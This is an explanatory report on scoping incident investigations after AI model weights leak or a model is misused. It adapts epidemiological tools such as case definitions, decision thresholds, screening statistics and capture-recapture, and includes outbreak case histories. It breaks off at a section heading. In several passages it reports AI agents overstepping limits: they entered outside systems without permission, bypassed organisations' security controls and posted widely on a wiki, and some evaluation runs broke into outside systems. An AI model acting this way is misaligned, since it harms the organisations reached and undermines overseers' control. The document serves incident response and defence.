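# Working out who was affected after AI model weights leak or a model is misused

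## What it means to scope an investigation when nobody knows who was affected

Scoping an incident investigation means deciding which people, organisations and systems to examine. Epidemiologists do it after a food poisoning outbreak or a laboratory leak, and security teams do it after a data breach. Developers of large AI models now face the same task when somebody copies a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or uses a model to do harm. Investigators have to choose where to look before they know who was affected, and if they choose badly, they may not find out.

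AI developers have little guidance written for them on scoping such an investigation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, finds that existing incident-response frameworks do not fit the risks specific to frontier AI. It calls for practice exercises on scenarios such as model theft, and for separate playbooks for companies that build models, companies that deploy them, and regulators.

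Suppose a developer's security team finds a data transfer it cannot explain. Three weeks ago, an unfamiliar account read most of the storage holding a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), and soon afterwards a similar volume of data left the company's network. Some of that night's logs are missing. Somebody may have stolen the model, or a contractor may have run a backup without telling anyone. The team must decide whose accounts and machines to examine, whether to warn the cloud provider, other developers, the government or the company's customers, and how much evidence each warning needs.

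A leak of model weights is plausible. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting, security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-point scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at that level can withstand ordinary attackers but remains vulnerable to technically advanced states. The ratings come from two unnamed people, so they are only a rough indication.

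### The affected population, the exposure zone and the case definition

The affected population is the set of people, organisations or systems that an incident reached or harmed. In the example, it might be one storage server and two staff accounts, or it might be empty if the transfer was a backup. Investigators do not know its members at the start and may never identify all of them.

Investigators who don't know who was affected can still draw an exposure zone, the set of people, accounts and machines that they treat as possibly affected and therefore examine, warn or protect. After a checkpoint leaks, for example, the zone might include every account that could read it that month, every machine that connected to the storage, and every contractor with a login. A zone this wide is over-inclusive, meaning that it takes in unaffected members in order to miss few affected ones. If the evidence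 pointed to one unfamiliar account, a targeted zone would include only that account and the machines it used.

An investigating team can find only what is in its search frame, meaning the set of records, accounts or systems it reviews. If the company deletes network logs after two weeks, any earlier activity is outside the frame, and a clean result from the remaining logs can't show whether anything happened then.

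To sort the members of the zone, investigators need a case definition, meaning written criteria for who or what counts as affected. The idea comes from public health. *Lesson 6*, a training text from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes a case definition as a set of clinical criteria with limits of time, place and person, which investigators must apply in the same way to everyone. CDC's *Outbreak and Case Definitions* gives as one example a student at a named high school whose fever and cough began between 4 and 24 January 2023.

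A version for the theft might cover any machine on the developer's network that sent more data outside the company between two given dates than its normal work explains. The first date should fall well before the suspicious night, because an intruder may have been inside the network for some time before copying anything.

Investigators rarely have the same quality of evidence for every case, so they grade them. In an outbreak, as CDC explains, a confirmed case usually has laboratory verification, a probable case has the typical symptoms without the laboratory result, and a possible case has fewer of the symptoms. For the stolen checkpoint the grades could work like this:

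- Confirmed: storage logs show the machine reading the weight files, and network logs show a matching volume leaving it for an outside address.
- Probable: the machine had access to the weights and sent out an unexplained volume of data, but no log shows which files it read.
- Possible: the machine had access and was running that night, and its logs are missing.

A case definition must leave out the exposure that investigators want to test. Including it is a common mistake, and CDC specifically warns against it. If investigators suspect that people who worked in a building's west wing fell ill more often, they must count illness across the whole building and then compare the wings. A team investigating a leak or misuse would make the same mistake if it suspected a contractor's login and defined a case as any machine accessed with that login. Every case would then implicate the contractor,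 and the team would miss any other way in.

Small changes in the wording of a case definition can also change who counts as a case. A CDC exercise on eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome, an illness that appeared in 1989, lists seven patients and two definitions. The original definition required a count of at least 2,000 eosinophils (a type of white blood cell) per cubic millimetre with no other known cause. The revised one lowered the count to 1,000 and added muscle pain severe enough to disrupt daily life. The revised definition excludes a patient with a count of 2,064 and milder pain, and includes one with a count of 1,670 and disabling pain. Both definitions yield four cases, so comparing only the totals would miss the change.

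### Four types of incident, and who holds the records

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of workshop slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposes two categories of AI incident. One covers attacks on AI systems, including model theft. The other covers harm from the use or malfunction of AI without a breach of the system's security. The split is useful for writing guidance, but harm that a thief does with a stolen model doesn't fit neatly into either category. The split also doesn't show who holds records that could identify the people affected, which an investigator needs to know early on. Who holds those records depends on what spreads, and incidents can be divided into four types on that basis.

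In a private theft, somebody takes the weights and keeps them, so only one or a few copies get out. The developer and any cloud company that hosts its storage have records of the intrusion, but records of what the model does afterwards are on the thief's own machines. The thief can also run the model without the safeguards that the developer applies to its commercial version, as ProtoThema notes. Those safeguards normally help the developer notice misuse.

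In a public leak, somebody posts the weights where anyone can download them. The first site to host the file may log who downloads it, but once people start passing on copies, nobody has a complete list of who has the weights. Companies that publish their weights on purpose already have this problem. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that people can run such models on their own hardware, which makes it harder to see how the models are used.

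When a customer misuses a hosted model through one or more accounts, the weights stay where they are. The model's output can spread, along with whatever the customer does with it. The developer is usually well placed to respond. According to CBS News, Anthropic could ban and report accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that might support biological weapons development, partly because the models run on a system the company oversees.

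Under zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs, so the content stays with the customer. OpenAI concedes in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious misuse becomes visible only across many interactions, or when people coordinate across accounts. The company previews an automated system that would look for such patterns and send OpenAI a limited signal about the type of activity, without the content. An investigator with only that signal would know that something had happened on an account but would have to ask the customer, who may be the suspect, what it was.

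In an agent incident, a developer's own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) reach outside systems without permission. The agents' activity is what spreads. The developer may have logs of what its agents did, and the outside system may have logs of what arrived. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that independent researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German programming wiki and rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, and people outside the company could reconstruct it only because the wiki kept its old versions.

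Investigators with different records can reach different conclusions about the same event. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) follows one incident through three investigations: one by the company that supplied the model, which can examine its internals; one by the firm that deployed it, which has partial access; and one by a regulator, which sees the system only from outside. A finding of no further victims therefore means little until the reader knows whose records the investigators searched.

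### Four populations that are easy to confuse

After a theft of weights, "those affected" can mean any of four groups:

- systems that the intruder touched on the way in and out;
- holders, meaning whoever now has a copy of the weights;
- users, meaning whoever runs that copy or sends it requests;
- people whom that use harms.

The sizes of these groups may be unrelated. An intruder might access forty machines and never use the model, or access one machine and pass a copy of the model to a criminal group that defrauds thousands of people.

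Investigators can often count the affected systems. A company knows roughly which machines and accounts it has, so the team can work through a finite list and mark each entry as confirmed, probable, possible or clear. If logs are missing, the team can at least say how many machines it could not check.

People who hold copies of leaked weights are hard to identify, because copying a file does not alter the original. Storage and network records may show that a copy left and where it went first, but they show little about where it went next. Users are even harder to identify, because a holder can offer the model to others over the internet, and those people may not know whose model it is.

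To count the people harmed, an investigator would need somebody to notice the harm, trace it to an AI model, and then trace it to this model rather than one of the many others that could have produced the same text or code. A person who loses money to a convincing message may notice the loss but can seldom trace it to an AI model. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, conclude that when harm is spread thinly over many people, detection may rest entirely on reports from those affected. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Companies run and monitor those services, but nobody monitors a stolen copy in that way, so the share of incidents that monitoring misses is presumably larger.

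Even a well-documented incident raises the question of what to count. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count a recurring failure as one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes across many people or deployments. In OpenAI's case, a lawsuit by California's attorney general alleges that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times in internal tests and had publicly reported only 27 of those cases, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organisations. These numbers cannot be checked against each other because the lawsuit's figures are for incidents and OpenAI's is for organisations notified.

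### Two ways to be wrong, and why the zone moves

An investigator who sets the scope of an incident can leave out people it affected or include many it did not. Any realistic definition produces both errors, which epidemiologists measure through sensitivity and specificity. CDC notes that case definitions often miss infected people with mild or no symptoms and may include people with a similar illness. OpenAI similarly warns customers in its developer documentation that its monitoring of agents can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and that a flag establishes only that somebody should review what the agent did.

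An investigation scoped too narrowly harms different people from one scoped too widely. A machine wrongly left out may still have an intruder on it, and an organisation wrongly left out gets no chance to change its passwords. Wrongly including people takes up investigators' time, puts innocent staff under suspicion and may mean reading the private material of customers who did nothing wrong. People who receive too many warnings also learn to ignore them.

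Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that OpenAI notifies an organisation when a model bypassed the organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its systems. In doubtful cases, the company leans towards sending the notice. It adds that a notice does not mean that anyone's system was compromised. Sending notices in doubtful cases seems sensible as a way to warn people, but it makes the published total a poor estimate of the affected population, since the total mixes clear cases with doubtful ones.

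The number of Australian government bodies affected is four or one, depending on the case definition. OpenAI named sites belonging to four bodies and said, in a statement quoted by Zahn, that models accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the confirmed unauthorised access was limited to one site, the Medicare statistics portal, and that the agents' dealings with the others involved public information. An investigation could report both numbers by listing confirmed and possible cases in separate columns.

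Investigators should expect to change the scope of an investigation as they learn more. In an outbreak, according to CDC, investigators usually begin with a loose case definition that includes possible cases, to learn the extent of the problem. They tighten it later, because counting people who don't have the illness distorts any test of what caused it. Investigators of AIDS and SARS instead began with narrow definitions, to be sure of what they were describing, and could broaden them once laboratory tests existed. After a weight theft, a team that knows which account the intruder used can start there and work outwards, but a team that has found only an unusual transfer has to start wide.

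The argument for starting wide is strongest for preserving evidence. CDC's axiom for field investigators, "Get it while you can", applies with some force to logs that a company deletes on a schedule. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* proposes an order of volatility for AI systems, under which investigators first collect whatever will disappear soonest. Investigators can save a log without having to read it or warn the people who appear in it. So the developer in the example could preserve records for the whole company, examine a few dozen machines and warn only its cloud provider, then examine more machines and warn more parties as the evidence came in.

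The scope of OpenAI's investigation widened over the summer of 2026. Its first public statement, on 21 July, concerned its models' intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By 29 July the review covered OpenAI's own network, Hugging Face and other third parties (OpenAI, 2026), and Quartz (2026) reported that the company had added four accounts on four further services. The 100-odd notices had gone out by 26 September. Part of this growth came from new evidence about the July incident, but much of it came because OpenAI had begun to search its older training and testing records for other incidents.

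A search of that kind is a look-back review, which examines stored records for earlier incidents that nobody noticed at the time. It can show how much a developer finds once it looks, but only within the limits of its own search and by its own criteria. Reports on outbreaks, laboratory releases and data breaches include cases where investigators later learned enough about who was affected to judge the zone they had drawn. AI incidents mostly lack such cases so far. Platform logs can tie misuse to accounts, and storage and network records can show when a transfer happened and how large it was, but neither can track a copy once someone else has it. The relevant evidence for tracking copies comes from experiments on model fingerprints, the natural or planted features that might let an investigator recognise a stolen model in use. Even without an incident to study, an investigator can calculate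 how many false alarms to expect from a test, given guesses at how many members of a zone would really be affected and how often the test errs.

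## How to calculate whether a zone is too wide or too narrow

An exposure zone is too wide if it includes units (machines, accounts or stored records) that cost more to examine than the examination is likely to save. It is too narrow if it leaves out units that would have repaid the cost. An investigator can check this with three numbers for each unit: the probability p that the incident affected it, the cost c of examining it, and the loss L that an examination would avoid if the unit is affected. Examining the unit costs c whatever turns up. Ignoring it costs L with probability p, or p × L on average. The unit therefore belongs in the zone when p × L exceeds c, or:

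p > c/L

As an invented example, suppose reading one record takes $50 of an analyst's time, and catching an affected record saves the developer $100,000 of harm. Then c/L is 0.0005, so the team should read any record with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being affected. This is worth the money even though nearly all the records the team reads will be unaffected.

Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to treat somebody who may be ill. *The threshold model revisited* sets out Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, in which a doctor assigns a value to each of four outcomes (treated or untreated, ill or well) and finds the probability of illness at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. The same method works for deciding whether to examine a unit. If examining a unit has a value of −c whether or not it was affected, ignoring an affected unit has a value of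 −L, and ignoring an unaffected unit has a value of zero, then examining and ignoring have equal expected value when the probability that the unit was affected is c/L.

The threshold depends on the action as well as the disease. As *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains, a doctor may treat malaria when it is not very probable, but will want to be nearly certain that a patient has cancer before starting chemotherapy. An incident team needs a separate zone for each action it might take. With L still at $100,000, saving a log for ten cents makes sense at a probability of one in a million. Sending a warning that costs its recipient $2,000 in checks requires a probability of 2%, and suspending an account at a cost of $20,000 requires 20%.

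The simple rule treats each unit separately, which is often wrong after a break-in. If one machine turns out to be compromised, p rises for every machine that shares a password with it, so the team should recalculate after each discovery. Losses can also overlap. If ten machines hold the same stolen password, the team can change it after finding any one of them, so examining the other nine is worth much less than $100,000 each. But if an intruder can return through any machine the team has missed, cleaning four out of five may achieve almost nothing, so the team should apply the rule to the whole group. Examining 200 machines costs $10,000, which is worth paying to prevent a $5 million loss if there is more than a 0.2% chance that the intruder is still on one of them.

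Delay raises the threshold, because examining a record can't prevent harm that has already happened. If the avoidable loss starts at $100,000 and halves every week, it is $6,250 after four weeks, and the threshold has risen from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 125. A shortage of analysts also raises it. A team that can read only 100 records this week should rank all the records by expected loss avoided per hour of work and start at the top. If the hundredth record has a 1% chance of being affected, the working threshold for that week is 1%, as though each reading cost $1,000.

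### How many flags are real

Investigators rarely know p for a single record. They usually start with a rough idea of how common affected records are, then run a screen, such as a keyword search or an AI classifier, that flags some records as suspicious. Three quantities describe how well a screen works:

- Sensitivity = affected records flagged ÷ all affected records
- Specificity = unaffected records cleared ÷ all unaffected records
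- Positive predictive value (PPV) = affected records flagged ÷ all records flagged

Positive predictive value is the p that an investigator needs for a flagged record. It depends on prevalence, meaning the share of all records that are affected, as well as on the screen. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, give the formula:

PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

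For a realistic prevalence, this example uses the counts in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reports that six of the 141,006 runs reviewed broke into outside systems. The example treats six as the true total and assumes a screen with 99% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, which are made-up rates that do not describe Anthropic's tools. On average, the screen would flag 5.94 of the six affected runs and 141 of the 141,000 unaffected ones, so about 4% of its flags would be correct.

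That share changes little with sensitivity. At 90% instead of 99%, it falls only from 4.0% to 3.7%. Specificity matters far more:

| Assumed specificity | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 6 | 1,410 | 0.4% |
| 99.9% | about 6 | 141 | 4% |
| 99.99% | about 6 | 14 | 30% |

The team should read every flagged record, because even a 4% predictive value is about 80 times the 0.05% threshold for reading one. It should not suspend an account because of a flag alone, since the threshold for suspension was 20%. The same arithmetic applies to a fingerprint test run on thousands of AI services, hardly any of which would be using the stolen model.

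In practice, nobody knows a new screen's specificity to two decimal places. Smith and colleagues faced this problem when Casey, the newborn child of one of them, tested positive for a disorder that affects about 1 in 250,000 babies. The test had given no positive results in 13,000 earlier newborns, which was compatible with a false-positive rate of zero, 1 in 13,000 or 3 in 13,000. The probability that Casey had the disorder was 100% at the first rate, 4.9% at the second and 1.7% at the third.

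They estimated the false positive rate by Bayesian reasoning, which combines a starting opinion with the data. Their starting opinion was equivalent to having seen one false positive in 1,000 earlier tests. Adding 13,000 real tests with no false positives gave an expected rate of 1 in 14,000, which implied a 5.3% chance that Casey was ill. Other reasonable starting opinions gave somewhat different answers. Casey turned out to be healthy, so the result was the test's first false positive.

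### Why a random sample usually finds nothing

A team without a good screen might read a random sample of the records to learn how serious the problem is. With six affected records in 141,006, the team will probably learn little. A sample of 3,000 covers about 2.1% of the records, so it has a 97.9% chance of missing any particular affected record and roughly an 88% chance (0.979 to the power six) of missing all six. The team would have to read about 55,000 records to have a 95% chance of catching even one.

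A sample with no affected records still limits how high the rate could be. If a proportion p of records is affected, the chance of drawing n records and finding none is (1 − p) to the power n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when colleagues reported no complications. None of the series of keyhole operations in the article included a major blood vessel injury that cost a patient a limb or their life, but the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

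For the 3,000 records, the ceiling is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so the full set could contain anywhere from zero to about 141 affected records. This assumes that analysts recognise every affected record they read. If they recognise only one in five, the sample is equivalent to 600 records read without error, and the ceiling rises to 0.5%, or about 705 records.

Sampling works better when it concentrates on suspicious material. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system for online platforms that uses risk scores to choose which items to sample, while a separate labelling step decides whether each item breaks the rules. Weighting each result by the inverse of its chance of selection then removes the bias from sampling risky items more heavily. Suppose a score places five of the six affected records among the riskiest 14,100. A team that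 reads 2,700 of those and 300 of the rest has about a 34% chance of missing all six, compared with 88% if it read 3,000 records drawn at random from the whole set. Each affected record found in the risky group counts as about 5 in the estimate, and one found in the rest would count as 423. The estimate is right on average, but a single find in the low-risk group would make it far too high.

Researchers who test AI models before release have the same shortage of events. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour too rare to appear in testing will occur with some regularity once the public uses a model. A failure that happens once in a million requests has a 99.7% chance of not appearing in 3,000 tests, but should happen about a thousand times in a billion requests.

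*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict such failures by estimating, for each test query, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, and by extrapolating from them the paper reports useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead estimates the probability of an individual rare event by sampling within a model's internal activity, and warns that finding a failure does not show how often it happens.

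Forecasts of this kind could give an incident team a starting value for p before it opens any logs. They can't identify the affected records. They may also be less accurate for deliberate misuse, because a person seeking harmful output does not choose requests at random.

### Correcting a count for the screen's errors

After a screen has run, the number of flags is a poor estimate of the number of affected records, because it includes false alarms and omits misses. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed how to adjust for both. Their estimator is:

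true prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The share flagged is the sum of true positives, prevalence × sensitivity, and false positives, (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity). Solving for prevalence gives the estimator. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, applies it to a study in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. With a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969, the corrected prevalence is 2.4%.

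That 2.4% has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so a conventional 95% interval would include zero. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, which another study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

The problem is much worse for rare events. If the assumed screen flags 147 of the 141,006 records, the estimator correctly gives about six affected records. But if the real specificity is 99.95% instead of 99.9%, the same 147 flags imply about 77 affected records, and if it is 99.89%, they imply minus eight. Edwards and colleagues explain that a negative answer means the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed flags. No developer is likely to know a screen's specificity to a hundredth of a percentage point, so the correction is close to useless at this prevalence.

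Researchers already use the estimator where AI models act as judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring the judge's error rates on examples with known answers and accounting for their uncertainty in the final interval. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the judge is barely better than chance, that is, when its sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1.

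The error rates also have to hold for the material the team is searching. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a classifier's error rates on 164 pairs of peer-review comments and used them to correct a count over 65,704 pairs. Some of those pairs were of a type missing from the calibration set, and the paper acknowledges that the error rates were not tested on that type. A developer who calibrates a screen on ordinary customer traffic and then uses it to look for a skilled intruder would be making a much bolder assumption.

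A screen that flags nothing gives little basis for estimating how many cases it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect in a system handling customer transactions. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and the paper concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about the actual number of defects.

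When analysts examine every flag by hand, they can avoid the specificity problem by dividing the number of confirmed cases by the screen's sensitivity to estimate the total. Six confirmed cases imply about six in all if the sensitivity is 99%, but 30 if it is 20%, which leaves 24 unfound. This method requires knowing the sensitivity, and Walter observes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that testers usually confirm only the positive results. They therefore never learn how many of the cleared records were actually affected. A developer could plant artificial affected records and count how many the screen catches, though this measures its performance only on the kinds of incident the developer thought to imitate.

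### Comparing two searches

Investigators can use two separate searches to estimate how many cases both missed, even without knowing how sensitive either search is. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers tag the animals they catch, release them and count how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one team searches network records and finds 40 affected machines, while another searches account records and finds 30. Twenty machines appear on both lists. The accounts team found 20 of the network team's 40, so it seems to find about half of all affected machines. If its 30 machines are half the total, the total is 60. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives the general formula, which is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap (40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60). The teams have found 50 different machines, so about 10 remain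 unfound.

*Hepatitis A surveillance* gives a version for small samples, Chapman's formula, with a confidence interval. For these numbers, the formula estimates 59.5 machines, with a 95% interval from about 50 to 70, so the teams could have found every machine already or be missing about 20.

The interval covers only chance, and it assumes that the method's conditions hold. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists four:

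- The population stays the same. An intruder who is still spreading between the two searches breaks this condition.
- Investigators can match cases across lists. If they fail to recognise 5 of the 20 shared machines because the two logs use different names, the estimate jumps from 60 to 80.
- Every case has the same chance of appearing on a given list. In a real intrusion, noisy activity tends to show up in both searches and careful activity in neither, which makes the estimate too low.
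- The searches do not depend on each other.

Independence is the condition an AI developer is most likely to violate. Suppose the accounts team had started from the network team's findings, and 28 of its 30 machines were already on the network team's list. The estimate would be 43 machines, of which the teams would have found 42, so the search would look almost complete. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* describes the same problem in disease reporting. When appearing on one list makes a case more likely to appear on the other, the estimated total is too small and reporting looks more complete than it is.

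This problem is worse when two teams search the same incomplete logs. Suppose 100 machines are affected, but the logs for 40 of them have been lost. The teams search the remaining logs, find 40 and 30 machines with 20 in common, and conclude that 60 are affected. That is the correct total for the machines in the remaining logs, but it leaves out the other 40. The teams would get the same answer if the missing logs covered 4,000 machines, however carefully and independently they worked.

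Researchers can't detect dependence between two lists from those lists alone. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* notes that testing for it requires at least three sources, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends three for that reason. Even three lists don't guarantee an unbiased estimate. In *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016) simulated populations of 5,000 cases and three overlapping surveillance systems, then tried five estimation methods under eight sets of conditions. No method was unbiased under all eight. In the most complicated conditions, methods that allowed for one detection affecting the next still had errors of 20–30%. Earlier reviewers had called the use of capture-recapture in epidemiology an "act of faith",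 but Braeye and colleagues encourage it where researchers understand how their sources depend on each other.

For an AI developer, the most useful second list is one that somebody else compiled from different records. Suppose outside organisations report ten affected machines, and the developer's teams, who found 50 machines, had found only five of those ten. The teams seem to have found about half of the affected machines, which suggests a total near 100 instead of 60. Ten reports are too few for a precise estimate (Chapman's interval runs from about 49 to 136), but this result would be a good reason to look for missing logs. When all the lists come from the developer's own systems, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

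### Searching in stages, and when to stop

Reading all 141,006 records at $50 each would cost $7.05 million and avoid at most $600,000 of harm. The average record has a 1 in 23,501 chance of being affected, far below the threshold of 1 in 2,000. A team can still search the whole set if it starts with a cheap screen. At five cents a record, the assumed screen would cost about $7,000, and reading the 147 records it flags would cost about $7,000 more. For about $14,000, the team would expect to find 5.94 of the six affected records. Anthropic has searched in stages at a much larger scale, passing 9.2 million of about 481 million transcripts to a second stage.

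Whether to screen a record before an analyst reads it depends on how likely the record is to be affected. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two cut-offs for a doctor who can order an imperfect test. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower cut-off, and should treat without testing above the upper one. With the costs and error rates assumed here, the lower cut-off is about one in a million and the upper one about 4.8%. Records between the two should be screened. Records above 4.8%, such as one showing that an unfamiliar account read a checkpoint on the night of a theft, should go straight to an analyst, because even a 1% chance that the screen wrongly clears such a record has a higher expected cost than reading it.

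The first stage should usually be wide, because analysts can discard a false alarm but will never see a record that the screen cleared. Moving from a strict setting, with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, to a looser one, with 99% for both, sends analysts about 1,270 more records, at a cost of $63,500. It also catches 1.14 more affected records on average, worth $114,000. The looser setting is worthwhile at these prices, but would not be if each affected record caused only $50,000 of harm. Analysts will also miss some of the affected records they read. If they recognise 95% of them, the two stages together catch 94%, or 5.6 of the six.

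A team should stop searching when reading the next record would cost more than the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose the team estimates by capture-recapture that 10 affected records remain among 100,000 unread ones, and that missing an affected record leads to $100,000 of harm. Each unread record has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being affected, so reading it prevents $10 of harm on average. If reading a record costs $50, the team should stop, even though it expects the missed records to lead to $1 million of harm. It should still run a new screen if one costs much less than $10 a record and can catch what the old one missed.

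A team that is too cautious about the unknown rate can spend far too much. After reading 3,000 random records and finding nothing, it might use the rule-of-three upper limit of 0.1% as the rate in the decision rule. That is twice the threshold, so the team would read everything, at a cost of about $7 million. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using upper limits in this way and recommends working with the full range of uncertainty. If the team starts from the estimate used for Casey's test, one event in 1,000, then 3,000 clean records lower the expected rate to 1 in 4,000. That is half the threshold, so the team can stop. But the calculation applies only to records like the ones sampled. If the logs from the night of the theft are missing, the team will learn almost nothing about them by reading another 3,000 records from other nights, and the money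 would be better spent on finding out whether the cloud provider kept a copy.

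## Case reports from outbreaks, contamination and laboratory releases

To decide whether somebody belongs in an exposure zone, an investigator must estimate how likely the incident is to have reached them. After an outbreak or a release of germs, investigators base that estimate on the first people known to be ill. They work out where those people had been and what they had in common, then look for others who were in the same places.

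### From the first cases to a zone

An investigation usually begins with a few cases that a doctor or a laboratory happened to notice. Investigators write a loose case definition, search for more people who meet it, and record who they are and where and when they fell ill. The pattern suggests how the disease spread, and therefore who else was exposed. Investigators can then tighten the definition and test whether exposed people fell ill more often than unexposed people.

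*Outbreak of occupational Brucella infection caused by live attenuated Brucella vaccine* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a small outbreak in Chongqing, China. In December 2020, health officials learned that 15 employees of a biological products company had antibodies to *Brucella*, bacteria that people usually catch from livestock. The officials looked for further cases, tested samples and interviewed employees. They also compared infected employees with those who had tested negative to see how their exposures differed.

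In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that is easy to treat when it infects the skin but often fatal when a person inhales the spores. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) reports that health agencies searched for cases in all 50 states through hospitals, laboratories, medical examiners and workplaces.

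For a confirmed case, investigators required a matching illness and either a culture of the bacterium or two supporting laboratory tests. For a suspected case, they accepted one supporting test or a link to a contaminated place. Accepting such a link builds the exposure into the case definition, which CDC's own training text warns against. This had little effect here, because all four suspected cases had a positive laboratory test. Insisting on laboratory evidence may have excluded people whose doctors treated skin anthrax as an infected spider bite and never took a sample, as Jernigan and colleagues concede.

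### Sverdlovsk: how a city became a narrow strip

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but US agencies suspected that a military microbiology facility in the city had accidentally released spores into the air. Who had been exposed depended on which explanation was right, because contaminated meat could have reached anyone who bought it, while an airborne release would have reached people downwind on a particular day.

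Much of the official response followed the meat theory. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes medical teams that gave antibiotics to patients' households and disinfected their kitchens, and highway checkpoints that confiscated uninspected meat. From mid-April, clinics in the district where most patients lived also offered a vaccine to healthy people aged 18 to 55. About 80% of the 59,000 eligible people took at least one dose. The vaccination campaign covered a wide area but excluded people over 55, who made up at least 14 of the 77 patients in the paper's case table.

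Meselson's team could not begin fieldwork until June 1992, and local medical officials told them that the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records. The team started from a list of 68 dead that the government had drawn up to compensate their families. They interviewed relatives and survivors, and read gravestones and pathologists' notes. Hospital lists recorded 48 deaths, and 46 of those people were also on the compensation list, so the compensation list looked nearly complete. It may be least complete for the military facility's own housing, where the team did no interviews. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a review of laboratory accidents, cites much higher estimates of about 105 deaths, according to witnesses, and as many as a thousand, according to one article.

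Investigators dated the release from patients who seemed not to fit the geographic pattern. Of the 66 patients with a known home and workplace, nine neither lived nor regularly worked in the affected southern part of the city, but five of those nine had attended military reserve classes at an army base there. The classes began on Monday 2 April, as one family's diary confirmed, and the men went home each evening, so they must have inhaled the spores during the daytime that week.

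The team then mapped where each patient probably was during the day. It placed most workers at their workplaces, the reservists at the base, and pensioners, night workers and people on holiday at home. This put 57 of the 66 in a strip about 4 km long, running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. The team raised the count to 60 by moving three people from their workplaces to their homes, which lay inside the strip. The lower figure is fairer, because the team already knew where the strip was when it moved them. Mapping everyone by home address would have worked badly, because 24 of these patients lived outside the strip, according to the paper's case table.

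According to weather records, 2 April was the only day between the reservists' arrival and the first recorded illness when the wind blew along the line of the strip. It came from that direction in fewer than 2% of reports for the rest of April. Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 km away.

So the team needed a date, a location for each patient and a record of the wind. It got the airport's weather data from an archive in Colorado, beyond the reach of whoever had taken the hospital files. Officials could have used the same facts if they had put them together in 1979, because at least 35 of the 77 patients fell ill after laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on 11 April, some more than a month later. Most people in the strip would still have been unaffected, since only 1–2% of workers at a ceramics factory inside it developed the disease.

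### The anthrax letters: a zone that left out postal workers

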